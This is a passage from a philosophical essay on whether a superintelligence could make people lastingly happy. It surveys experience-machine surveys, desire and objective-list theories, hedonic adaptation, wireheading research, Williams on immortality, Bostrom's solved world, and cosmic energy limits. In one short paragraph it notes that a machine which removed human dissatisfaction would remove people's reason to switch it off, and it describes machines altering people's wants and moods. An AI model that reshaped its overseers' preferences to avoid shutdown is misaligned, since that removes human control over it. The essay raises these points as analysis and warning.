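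De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. His best evidence is the Monaco version, in which half the students turned down both reality and riches. His results also give some support to Nozick. About half of the students would leave everyone they knew for an outside world they had heard nothing about, which is hard to explain if reality counted for nothing, though some may have assumed that life there would be much the same. When De Brigard added that life outside would be nothing like their life so far, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

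Smith also disputed the word "bias". A woman who refuses to leave her husband and home for a better life elsewhere may be holding on to things of value, which is not irrational.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to write a version that favoured neither side. First-year marketing and philosophy students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and the students were asked which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and society. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine. Among 79 other students who considered Nozick's own version, 13 (16 per cent) chose it.

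This gap of nearly 40 points is often put down to status quo bias, but the two stories differ in many other ways. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes about 16 points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. The last figure matches the difference found in a 2011 experiment, in which 60 per cent chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in it and 48 per cent when he had not. In the 2012 experiment, the same change seems to have made almost no difference. Status quo bias may therefore explain only a modest part of the refusals.

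The story is also hard to interpret because Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could think that reality is good for him and still choose the machine because it would give him so much pleasure. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) therefore uses a version in which both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life.

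The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. Anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would also choose reality, since they would lose no happiness by doing so. That is a fair criticism, though only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. The experiment is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

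Weijers has since put a revised version of Nozick's offer to 140 people in the United States, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. Another 101 people read a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Of these, 68 per cent would accept, although they would meet only simulated copies of the people they loved. These results come from conference slides, but the difference is large.

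| The choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or not | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in a machine or return to an undescribed real life | About 24 students | 46% |
| Stay in a machine or return to prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in a machine or return to wealth in Monaco | About 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris: a very enjoyable machine life or a much less enjoyable real one | 77 students | 55% |
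| For Boris: a machine life or an equally happy real one | 81 people online | 10% |
| Enter a machine or stay in reality with family and friends | 140 people online | 42% |
| Enter a machine or stay in reality after family and friends have left | 101 people online | 68% |

These experiments weaken Nozick's argument a good deal. He relied on nearly everyone refusing the machine, but the share who refuse depends on the wording, the amount of pleasure on offer and who else is still outside. Still, strict hedonism implies that contact with reality doesn't matter when two lives are equally pleasant, and few people seem to believe that. It is more plausible that most people value reality but would trade it for enough pleasure, or for company.

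De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, makes a stronger claim and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these users know that the world is virtual, and the people they meet there are real. Nozick had already granted that a shared machine would be less objectionable than one that isolated each person.

### Desire theory and Parfit's addict

A desire theorist can explain the refusals without claiming that reality is good for everyone. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine would give them neither. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites a deeper argument from Peter Railton, that nothing can be valuable for a person unless it would appeal to him at least somewhat if he were thinking rationally and knew what it involved. It would be odd to tell the father that his life was going splendidly if nothing in it appealed to him even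 after he had thought it over. The same paper mentions Stoicus, a character who has no sensory pleasures but plausibly has a good life. If all he wants is peace and quiet and he gets it, desire theory explains why his life is good.

But some wishes bring misery when they come true. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) adds the case of a woman whose wish comes true only after her death and makes no difference to her children, so it is hard to say whom it benefits. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a man who wants to eat a pie that would not improve his wellbeing, perhaps because it contains something that would make him ill. The usual fix is to count only what he would advise himself to want if he knew all the relevant facts. This excludes his desire for the pie, but it doesn't solve the problem for desires that people would still have if they were fully informed.

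In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful if you satisfy it within the hour, and the drug will give no pleasure and do no harm. Otherwise your life will go on as before.

If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, you should gladly accept ten years of addiction to the drug, because it would add about 3,650 very strong desires, all satisfied. Hardly anyone thinks this would be an improvement, and learning more about the drug would not change their minds.

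Parfit's answer for desire theorists is to count only global desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. You would rather not be an addict, so the addiction doesn't make your life better, however many mornings you crave an injection and get it. This is a good answer as long as your global desires remain your own. But a machine that could create a craving for an injection could presumably also create a global desire to be an addict.

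### Wants that have shrunk

Wants can also change without any machine. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The deprived people Sen described, who come to accept their lot, are a more serious case.

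A girl who goes to school might come to want ten equally important things and get six, while her sister, whose family keeps her at home, learns to want only three and gets them all. If wellbeing is the proportion of wants satisfied, the sister at home is better off, with 100 per cent against 60. A desire theorist could instead count the wants satisfied, which puts the educated sister ahead by six to three. But counting also favours Parfit's addict. A machine would have a reason to remove wants that are hard to satisfy if wellbeing were measured by proportion, and to add easy ones if it were measured by number.

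The theorist could instead ask what the second sister would want if she had grown up with more choices. That seems the right question, but answering it requires a way to tell a shrunken want from a sensible one. A runner who loses a leg and takes up the piano has also adapted her preferences, and few people would call her a victim of them. The sister is probably different because she has lost something worth having, such as an education. But in saying so, the theorist relies on an idea of what is worth having that does not come from the sister's desires.

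### Goods that nobody has to want

Objective-list theorists begin with that idea. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement, so they can explain most directly what the second sister lacks and what is wrong with the deceived child's life. On their view, Parfit's injections are worthless because they add nothing on the list.

Railton's point now counts against the theory. If the father has no interest in learning anything new, and would have none even after full reflection, it seems strange to insist that a course in astronomy would be good for him. A superintelligence could also use the theory to justify lecturing people endlessly for their own good. A defender can answer that something may be good for a person without anyone being entitled to force it on him, and that a forced relationship would hardly count as friendship.

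Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts, and the literature offers no agreed method. Hedonists suspect that the lists contain things that usually give pleasure. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that moral judgements influence how people compare pairs of lives, such as the deceived child's and that of a child with honest friends. A life in the real world can do other people good, which makes it admirable without making it better for the person living it. This may well explain some of the difference, but it fits the deceived child less well, since she could help just as many people as the other child.

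Some philosophers combine the theories. Fanciullo (2020) proposes amended versions of hedonism, including one in which enjoyment adds more to wellbeing when its object is worth enjoying. On that view, an hour's pleasure in a friend's company could be worth more than an equally pleasant hour of flattery from a machine. The view keeps the hedonist's point that joyless goods do little for anyone, but it requires a list of what is worth enjoying.

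### Three lives for one man

The household machine now offers the father three ways to spend his remaining years. It can stimulate his brain so that he feels constant bliss in an armchair. He would still want to see his son and walk in the hills, but he would feel no distress at doing neither. The machine can instead change his wants until he asks only for tea, television and an early night, and then always provide them. Or it can help him live a full life, in which he makes up with his son, learns to cook and often loses at chess.

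| Life | Average feeling (out of 10) | Wants satisfied, weighted by strength | Friendship, knowledge and achievement (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bliss | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Altered wants | 7 | 100% | 2 |
| Full life with some frustration | 6 | 70% | 9 |

Hedonism ranks bliss first, then the altered wants, then the full life. Simple desire theory ranks the altered wants first, then the full life, then bliss. A list of friendship, knowledge and achievement ranks the full life first and bliss last. Because each theory ranks a different life first, a machine could carry out its instructions perfectly and still give the father the life that another theory ranks worst.

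The rankings depend on which wants we count and whether the machine changes them. If we judge the altered life by the wants he started with, it might satisfy 30 per cent of them, and the full life ranks higher on desire theory too. If the machine also made him want nothing except bliss, life in the armchair would satisfy 100 per cent of his wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a milder version of this problem: desire theory implies that the minority who want to enter Nozick's machine would be better off inside.

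Most objective lists also include pleasure. Let *w* be its share of the total weight, with the rest going to the other three goods. Bliss is then worth 10*w*, and the full life 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 3*w*. Bliss is worth more only if *w* is above 9/13, about 69 per cent. Many of the people who chose the machine for Boris may hold a list like this, with a large weight on pleasure and a smaller one on everything else.

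### Pearce's engineered bliss

Enthusiasts for engineered happiness may want more than a life of passive pleasure. David Pearce, a British philosopher, argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that humans should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in themselves and other animals. Natural selection favoured pain and low mood because they helped genes to spread, which is no reason to keep them. Pearce would replace them with "gradients of bliss", in which everyone would feel extremely well all the time but some things would still feel better than others. People could then go on learning, choosing and caring about one another.

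Suppose the father feels −3 on days when he quarrels with his son and +5 on days when they get on. Adding 95 to both gives 92 and 100. The gap is still 8 points, so he has as much reason as before to avoid a quarrel, but he feels wonderful even on his worst days. Some people are already cheerful by temperament, and many of them have jobs, close friends and sound judgement. The aim is coherent, though whether a brain could stay so far above the usual range is a separate question.

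Pearce's proposal does well in the comparison. If it raised the father's average feeling in the full life from 6 to 9 and changed nothing else, that life would be better by the hedonist's standard and no worse by the other two. It also avoids most of Nozick's objections, because the father would still act in the real world among real people. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive options. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for an experience pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a different thought experiment, because such a pill changes how people feel about the world but not how they perceive it. The pill is therefore a poor test of Nozick's argument, though it tests Pearce's quite well.

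Nozick would probably still have objected. He wanted emotions to fit the facts, and hoped for "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". If the son died, the father's mood might drop from 98 to 91. He would notice the loss and might organise a beautiful funeral, but it is doubtful that a man who feels better than anyone alive today is grieving. Pearce could answer that caring is what matters in grief and the agony adds nothing. Most of us would let a depressed widow have treatment even if her misery was fitting, but few doctors would want her to feel delighted on the day of her husband's funeral.

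A strict hedonist has trouble defending the gradients. Every dip from 100 to 92 wastes pleasure, so the dips are justified only if they serve a practical purpose, such as keeping people alert enough to look after themselves and one another. If a superintelligence looked after everyone, the dips would no longer serve that purpose, and the hedonist would have no reason to prefer Pearce's busy, cheerful people to the man in the armchair.

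### Galaxies of very small happy minds

The machine also wouldn't have to use people at all. In *Losing the Future*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They expect a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about conscious happiness, so they regard even this outcome as one of the luckier accidents. They would still call it a tragedy compared with what the future could have been. They hope for a future in which people care about one another and live full lives, with "complicated happiness bound to the events of our lives".

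Many people seem to doubt that a future of constant pleasure would be good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2021 study by Kimberly Inglis at a Chinese university. Participants considered a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high without any virtual reality. Only 5.3 per cent called this a good future that we should want to achieve. Some may have been disgusted by the thought of drugs, or may have imagined that the beings would be bored, which the description rules out. Participants were also judging a whole world, so their answers may reflect moral views as well as views about wellbeing.

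A hedonist can reply that the tiny minds don't find their existence boring, even if a trillion identical things look dreary to us from outside. Each mind has what makes our best moments good, and has it all the time. Suppose the matter in one human brain could support a million such minds, each with a tenth of the pleasure of a very happy person. The same material would then produce a hundred thousand times as much pleasure. The hedonist will say that anyone who prefers the single human life is giving up an enormous amount of joy for something more interesting to contemplate. She can add that the richest pleasures may need complicated minds, in which case the best use of the matter would look much less bleak.

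Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything the hedonist says about how the minds feel. They object that pleasure is only one of the many things people care about, and that this universe has lost the others. If they are right about what people care about, the hedonist has to argue that people are mistaken, much as she argues they are about the deceived child.

Even a hedonist about wellbeing need not support filling the galaxies in this way. Hedonism is a theory of what makes a life good for the one who lives it. It does not imply that we should create as many pleasant lives as possible, or turn existing people into raw material for them. Those conclusions require a further moral claim, that the best world is the one with the most total pleasure. The father could believe that only pleasure is good for him and still object to being replaced by a million small minds, since none of their pleasure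 would be his.

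## Whether happiness could last without end

The claim is that superintelligent machines could make happiness, whatever it consists of, last forever. They could fail because good feelings fade, a person tires of living or becomes somebody else, or the universe runs out of usable energy.

### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to running on a treadmill. They thought emotions work like the sense of smell, which stops registering a constant odour within minutes. After a change in circumstances, felt happiness tends to drift back towards its earlier level, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) explain in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that adaptation is useful because letting steady conditions fade into the background frees attention for new events, which are more likely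 to need a response.

Whether a machine would have to keep improving someone's life to keep them happier depends on whether they adapt completely to each improvement. Suppose the father's mood depends on how far his life exceeds what he is used to, and that every year he gets used to half the difference. A better flat that lifts his mood by 8 points at first will lift it by 4 after one year, 2 after two and 1 after three. To keep him 8 points up, the machine would have to improve his life by another 4 points every year for ever. But if he only ever gets used to 40 per cent of an improvement, he keeps 4.8 of the 8 points for good.

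The most famous evidence that people adapt completely to good and bad luck comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, their neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. Many psychologists later cited the study as showing that neither good nor bad luck makes much lasting difference to happiness.

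The study of lottery winners and accident victims could not show anybody's happiness rising or falling back, because it interviewed everyone only once. Diener and colleagues calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the neighbours used for comparison, which most psychologists would call a large difference. The winners were slightly happier than the neighbours. That difference could be chance, but a sample of 44 people could also easily miss a real gain.

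Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) had far better data for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. The estimated effect on happiness was less than half as large, and the effects on happiness and mental health were both statistically indistinguishable from zero.

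Money left these winners more satisfied with their lives, mainly because they were happier with their finances, but it did not clearly improve how they felt from day to day, which is what matters to a hedonist. The effects were also small. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that $100,000 does about as much good in the long run as cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. They surveyed nobody in the first five years after a win, so they may have missed a larger early thrill that faded.

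Studies of misfortune also find that adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and then hardly recovered. In *Does happiness adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee applied a different statistical method to the British data and estimated that people regain 30 to 50 per cent of the satisfaction they lose. The textbook chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026) adds that many of Lucas's participants were old and in declining health, which could hide some adaptation.

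Lucas and others also tracked more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) that people who lost their jobs did not fully recover their former satisfaction, even after finding new work. According to Replication Index, later studies with better controls did not confirm this lasting effect, but satisfaction does stay low for as long as people are out of work. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* found a gap in life satisfaction among 355 East Germans that was still there after 20 years. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who lose jobs and people who keep them.

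Adaptation to good events looks stronger, though the evidence is mixed. Diener and colleagues report that marriage gave Germans only a short lift on average, whereas *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* lists marriage among the events with lasting effects. In a randomised trial that Replication Index describes, very poor families in Latin America received solid prefabricated houses to replace their shacks. They stayed happier with their housing, but the gain in their overall life satisfaction disappeared within about 28 months. If this pattern is general, a superintelligence would do more lasting good by removing miseries such as pain than by adding luxuries.

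Some apparent adaptation may come from how people use rating scales. A man whose life improves may raise his standard for a ten and keep answering seven. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* examined plots of people's satisfaction over ten years. Among 1,127 people whose plots had moved by more than a point in total, only 147 met even a loose definition of returning to where they started. Complete adaptation therefore seems to be the exception, at least over a decade or two, but nobody has data on what happens after two hundred years.

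### Wanting and liking

A machine could also act directly on the father's brain without changing his circumstances. Writers on AI call this wireheading. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their brains, which researchers called pleasure centres. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some starved when they had one hour a day to choose between the current and food.

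In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", the urge to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They measure liking in rats by watching the animals' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

Many scientists once thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by destroying 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of some rats. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue and eat more food without liking it more. Panagis, Vlachou and colleagues (2022) write in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Reward* that the electrical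 stimulation in many animal experiments activates this system indirectly. A rat that compulsively presses a lever for such stimulation may therefore feel an overwhelming urge to press it but little pleasure.

There is less evidence from humans, but it supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which apathetic patients still gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. In another study, cocaine users had two buttons and kept pressing the one that delivered a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that both were worthless.

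Two patients with electrodes in their brains are better known. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath published the case of a young man called B-19, whose sexual orientation he was trying to change. The man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when Heath took it away. Heath described him as euphoric. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later reviewed the reports and found no record of the man saying it felt good, though he was sexually aroused and plainly wanted to press again. The other patient, whose doctors described her in 1986, had an electrode for chronic pain. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that worked the control. At times she begged her family to keep the control from her, then soon demanded it back.

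These are only two cases, and neither patient's feelings are certain. But they suggest how a machine could go badly wrong if it judged happiness by what people seek. It would conclude that the father had never been happier because he never lets go of the button.

To produce pleasure, the machine would have to hit a different, more delicate target. Berridge argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that liking depends on a few small "hotspots" that are easily disrupted, while the circuits for wanting are large and robust. He thinks this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* notes that in rodents, activity in these regions can increase or decrease liking depending on the exact spot. A superintelligence could probably be that precise, but no experiment has kept an animal in strong pleasure for years.

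### What pain and dissatisfaction do

There are good reasons to think a brain can be happier than most brains are. Diener and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the groups in one review felt more positive emotion than negative, that people differ in their usual level of happiness, and that part of the difference is inherited. Usual levels can also change. In one German sample followed for 17 years, 24 per cent of people changed significantly between the first five years and the last five. A machine that could give everyone the temperament of the most cheerful people alive would be reproducing something that already occurs naturally.

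Going further is riskier, because the mechanisms it would alter are useful. Pain warns people of damage, teaches them to avoid what caused it, and makes them rest an injured limb. Children born unable to feel it bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, and many die young. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, has fared better. She feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, and had reached her sixties before doctors discovered why. But she has often burned herself on the stove and noticed only when she smelled her skin burning.

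People might ignore a machine that warned them of injury without causing pain. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build such a system for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy. His team fitted pressure sensors that set off a light or a buzzer, but patients ignored the signal when they wanted to continue what they were doing. The team then tried electric shocks on a part of the body that could still feel, and patients switched the system off before doing anything that would trigger it. Brand concluded that a warning works only if it hurts and the person cannot turn it off.

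Unlike Brand, a superintelligence could watch over the father and move his hand away from the stove. It could also repair his joints every night, so that he would never need to rest them. He would then need pain much less, but without it he would be safe only as long as the machine kept working.

Dissatisfaction is harder to replace. It prompts people to leave bad jobs and repair friendships, and boredom pushes them to look for something better. A machine could do some of this for the father by telling him when a friendship needed attention, provided he still cared enough to act on the advice. But the machine can also use his dissatisfaction to detect when it has misunderstood him. In an assistance game, a man who cannot be dissatisfied has no reason to switch the machine off, so the redesign would remove one of the few checks on whether it was a good idea.

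Mania is a further warning that prolonged elation can impair judgement. People in a manic episode may feel magnificent for weeks while they empty their bank accounts and alienate their families. Pearce's gradients of bliss are meant to preserve judgement as mood rises, but nobody knows whether they would work at moods far above the ordinary range.

### Williams on the tedium of immortality

Suppose a machine could keep a person feeling well indefinitely. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the person would still have no reason to want to live for ever. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old, having been 42 for three centuries. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

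Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive. A person who will be alive tomorrow would rather have a good dinner than a bad one, but dinner is not why he wants to be alive. Others, such as wanting to see a grandchild grow up, give a person a reason to go on living. Williams calls these categorical. He thinks an endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is the same person who wants it now, and if it serves the aims that person now has in wanting to survive.

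Williams then argues that if Elina's character stays much the same, everything that could happen to such a person and mean something to her will eventually have happened, so her categorical desires will run out and she will be bored. If her character instead keeps changing so that she always has new desires, the person who has them a thousand years from now will not be living for anything Elina cared about. Williams accepts that death can be harmful and usually comes too early, but he thinks it can also come too late.

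A drug that removed boredom would not satisfy him. In his view, boredom is close to a perception, because through it a person notices that her surroundings no longer offer anything that matters to her. Removing the feeling without changing the situation would be like curing a man of loneliness by making him forget what friends are. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with the drug.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agrees that people have no wish to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can. But others, including good food, sex, music and prayer, keep their appeal if people don't have too much of them at once. No single activity has to stay absorbing for ever, because a life can contain a changing mixture. Fischer also doubts that someone who kept changing would have to become a different person.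 People change a great deal between 20 and 70 without thinking that they have been replaced. If the changes in an endless life came about through experience and reflection, as these do, it could still be one person's life.

Fischer has shown that Williams's conclusion isn't inevitable, but his evidence comes from lives of less than a century. A man who has loved Schubert's music for 60 years may well still love it after 600, but we can only guess whether he would after 60 million.

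Forgetting would help keep pleasures fresh. The father can enjoy a detective film again after ten years because he no longer remembers who did it, and over ten thousand years he would forget nearly everything. But forgetting also makes the second half of Williams's dilemma more serious, because a man who remembers none of his first nine thousand years is rather like a descendant of his earlier self. Parfit argued that such a gradual succession may contain most of what matters in survival, even if it isn't strictly one person's life. Someone who accepts this has little reason to worry about Williams's dilemma, but someone who wants to be there himself should perhaps hope for a very long life and not an endless one.

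Elina could stop taking the elixir. Williams's argument is much stronger against happiness that people cannot end than against happiness they can end when they have had enough.

### Fun, and a world with nothing left to do

Yudkowsky took up the problem of boredom in a series of posts in 2008 and 2009 that he called fun theory. As in *Value is Fragile*, he thinks boredom is worth keeping, but he counts an experience as novel only if it teaches something new. Someone who has learned to solve one kind of maze learns nothing new from the ten-thousandth maze of that kind, even though its walls are in different places. A mind of fixed size will run out of things it can learn, and therefore of novelty.

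He answers that people should gradually become more intelligent. Cleverer people get bored sooner, but they can also take up challenges that used to be beyond them. Their intelligence should grow slowly enough for them to make sense of their new abilities, and fast enough to keep giving them something to do. This answers Williams only if people who grow this way remain the same people, and it works indefinitely only if there is no limit to how far minds can grow.

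Yudkowsky also wanted people to go on solving their own problems, because life loses much of its interest if a superior being keeps stepping in. He suggested that a superintelligence might improve the background rules of life, much like changing the laws of nature, and let people work out what to do under them. But people could fail to solve the problems it left to them.

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do if machines left them nothing that needed doing. In this "solved world", other activities would lose their purpose along with paid work. Exercise would be pointless if a pill kept people equally fit, and so would choosing furniture if a machine could predict a person's taste better than he could. Machines might even be better at looking after children.

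Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. The technology he imagines could easily remove the feeling. It could, for example, keep a man fascinated by his boiling kettle for a million years. Many people would still call his life boring, however he felt about it.

According to Bostrom, people in a solved world could still have pleasure, rich experiences, and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. If the father wants to beat his neighbour at chess by his own efforts, a win with a machine's help would not count. Other people can create purposes too. If his son wants a letter that his father wrote himself, only the father can supply it.

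The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits had raised the strongest doubt about this decades earlier. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that people in a perfect world would have nothing else to do. But the book ends with a vision of people who are told that they have only been playing games and conclude that their lives are not worth living.

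Thomas Hurka, another Canadian philosopher, answered in 2006 that succeeding at something difficult is good even if the result has no use. Chess gives his view some support, because people still play it in enormous numbers and admire those who play well, even though computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. But most players also have jobs and families that need them, so the popularity of chess is weak evidence about lives that consist only of games.

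Purposes that depend on other people are more promising, but they are fragile. A father's letter to his son matters only while the son prefers his father's clumsy sentences to the machine's perfect ones, and a machine that can alter moods can also alter that preference. Bostrom's book assumes for the sake of argument that the practical and political problems have all been solved, so it is not a forecast.

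### Finite minds

A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If it changes once a second, it must return to an earlier setting within about 17 minutes. If it follows fixed rules and nothing outside disturbs it, it will then repeat the same sequence forever.

Physics limits how much information can fit into a region of a given size and energy. For a human brain, this limit, called the Bekenstein bound, is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The number of possible states is 2 raised to that power, which is huge but finite. A mind that lasts forever without growing must therefore return to some of its states again and again, though chance or outside events can vary the order.

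A mind can postpone exact repetition with little growth, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states it can be in. Remembering its whole life takes much more memory, since the record gets longer every day. An immortal whose memory stays the same size must therefore keep forgetting, and will eventually repeat earlier thoughts without knowing it. A hedonist can still count the pleasure of each repetition, but the repetitions add nothing for someone who hopes to keep learning.

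### How long the universe allows

Growing and thinking both take energy. In "Time Without End" (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how life might go on forever with a limited supply of energy. Astronomers then believed that the expansion of the universe was slowing. Dyson assumed that a colder mind thinks more slowly but uses less energy for each thought.

Suppose a civilisation uses half of its energy on its first thousand years of experience. It then cools down, so that the next thousand years use only a quarter of the original supply, the next an eighth, and so on. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1, so the energy never runs out. Each thousand years of experience takes longer than the last by an outside clock, partly because the civilisation has to hibernate while it gets rid of its heat, but nobody inside would notice the slowdown.

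In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space contains a constant amount of energy, which drives distant galaxies apart faster and faster. Nothing that leaves here now, even light, can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. A civilisation could therefore gather only a finite amount of matter and energy. Theory also predicts that the edge of the reachable region gives off a faint glow, with a temperature of about 2 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. A mind can't cool below the temperature of its surroundings without using energy.

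This breaks Dyson's sum, because once the civilisation can get no colder, the energy it needs for each period of thought stops falling. The series becomes, say, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛, and the energy is gone. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman made this case in "Life, the Universe, and Nothing" (2000), and concluded that life in such a universe can have only finitely many thoughts. They believed that Dyson's plan would fail even without the acceleration. Dyson replied that their argument applied to digital minds, and that an analogue mind might escape it in a universe whose expansion did not accelerate.

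One possible way out is a computer that never erases anything, because computing only has to use energy when it erases information. But if such a computer has a fixed memory, it must eventually repeat itself, and correcting its errors would use energy anyway. Another is that the expansion of the universe may not keep accelerating. Results published in 2024 and 2025 by DESI, a large survey of galaxies, hint that the energy of empty space is weakening. If it faded away, Dyson's plan might become possible again, but the evidence is not yet conclusive.

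The limit is very distant. If a civilisation turned all the matter in our local group of galaxies into energy and used it at the lowest possible temperature, it could erase roughly 10<sup>112</sup> bits. If a year of human experience takes 10<sup>24</sup> erasures, which is only a guess, ten billion people could each live for about 10<sup>78</sup> years.

Other things would probably end their happiness much sooner. If the civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting ten million. With any constant risk, however small, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. To have a real chance, it would have to reduce the yearly risk quickly towards zero.

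Suppose people adapt completely to better conditions (the "hedonic treadmill"), so that each year has to be 2 per cent better than the last to keep them happy, and the matter they need grows at the same rate. Even if the first year took only one atom, they would need every atom in the observable universe after about 9,300 years.

| What would end the happiness | Roughly when |
|---|---|
| A need for 2 per cent more matter every year | 9,300 years |
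| A yearly one-in-a-million risk of destruction | 1 million years on average |
| The death of the sun, if people have not left | 5 billion years |
| The death of the last ordinary stars, if people have no other source of energy | 100 trillion years |
| The exhaustion of all energy within reach | 10<sup>78</sup> years of experience each |

A million years of happiness would lack very little that people now alive can imagine wanting from endless happiness. Krauss and Starkman's argument does not rule out a span that long. Williams's objection is also weaker against it, since nobody knows whether a well-designed life would grow tedious after three hundred years or three hundred million. But a finite span does not avoid hedonic adaptation, which wore away the rehoused families' extra satisfaction with life as a whole in little more than two years.

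## Whether one future could satisfy everyone

A superintelligence might keep the father happy for a million years and still be unable to satisfy his neighbours, because some of the things people want are incompatible. No machine could provide them all, however powerful it was.

### Wants that contradict one another

The father and his neighbour both want to be this year's village chess champion, but only one of them can be, however capable the household machine is. Other conflicts are about how everyone lives. A believer may want the whole world to worship her god, while an atheist may want religion to die out.

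Some wishes can't be fulfilled by a machine that guarantees the outcome. Suppose the father hopes that a woman he has met will fall in love with him of her own accord. The machine could alter her feelings, but then he would not have what he hoped for. It can introduce them and help him dress better, but it can't promise him her love without interfering with her feelings. An artificial companion built to adore him would not fulfill his hope either, presumably because somebody designed her feelings to suit him. His objection can't be that she had no choice, since people don't choose whom they fall in love with. The machine also can't simply give him a chess title that he wants to win unaided.

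Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. The British economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A coat is just as warm if the neighbours buy one too. But if all 100 people in a village want to be among its ten richest, 90 will be disappointed, whether the average income is $2,000 or $2 million.

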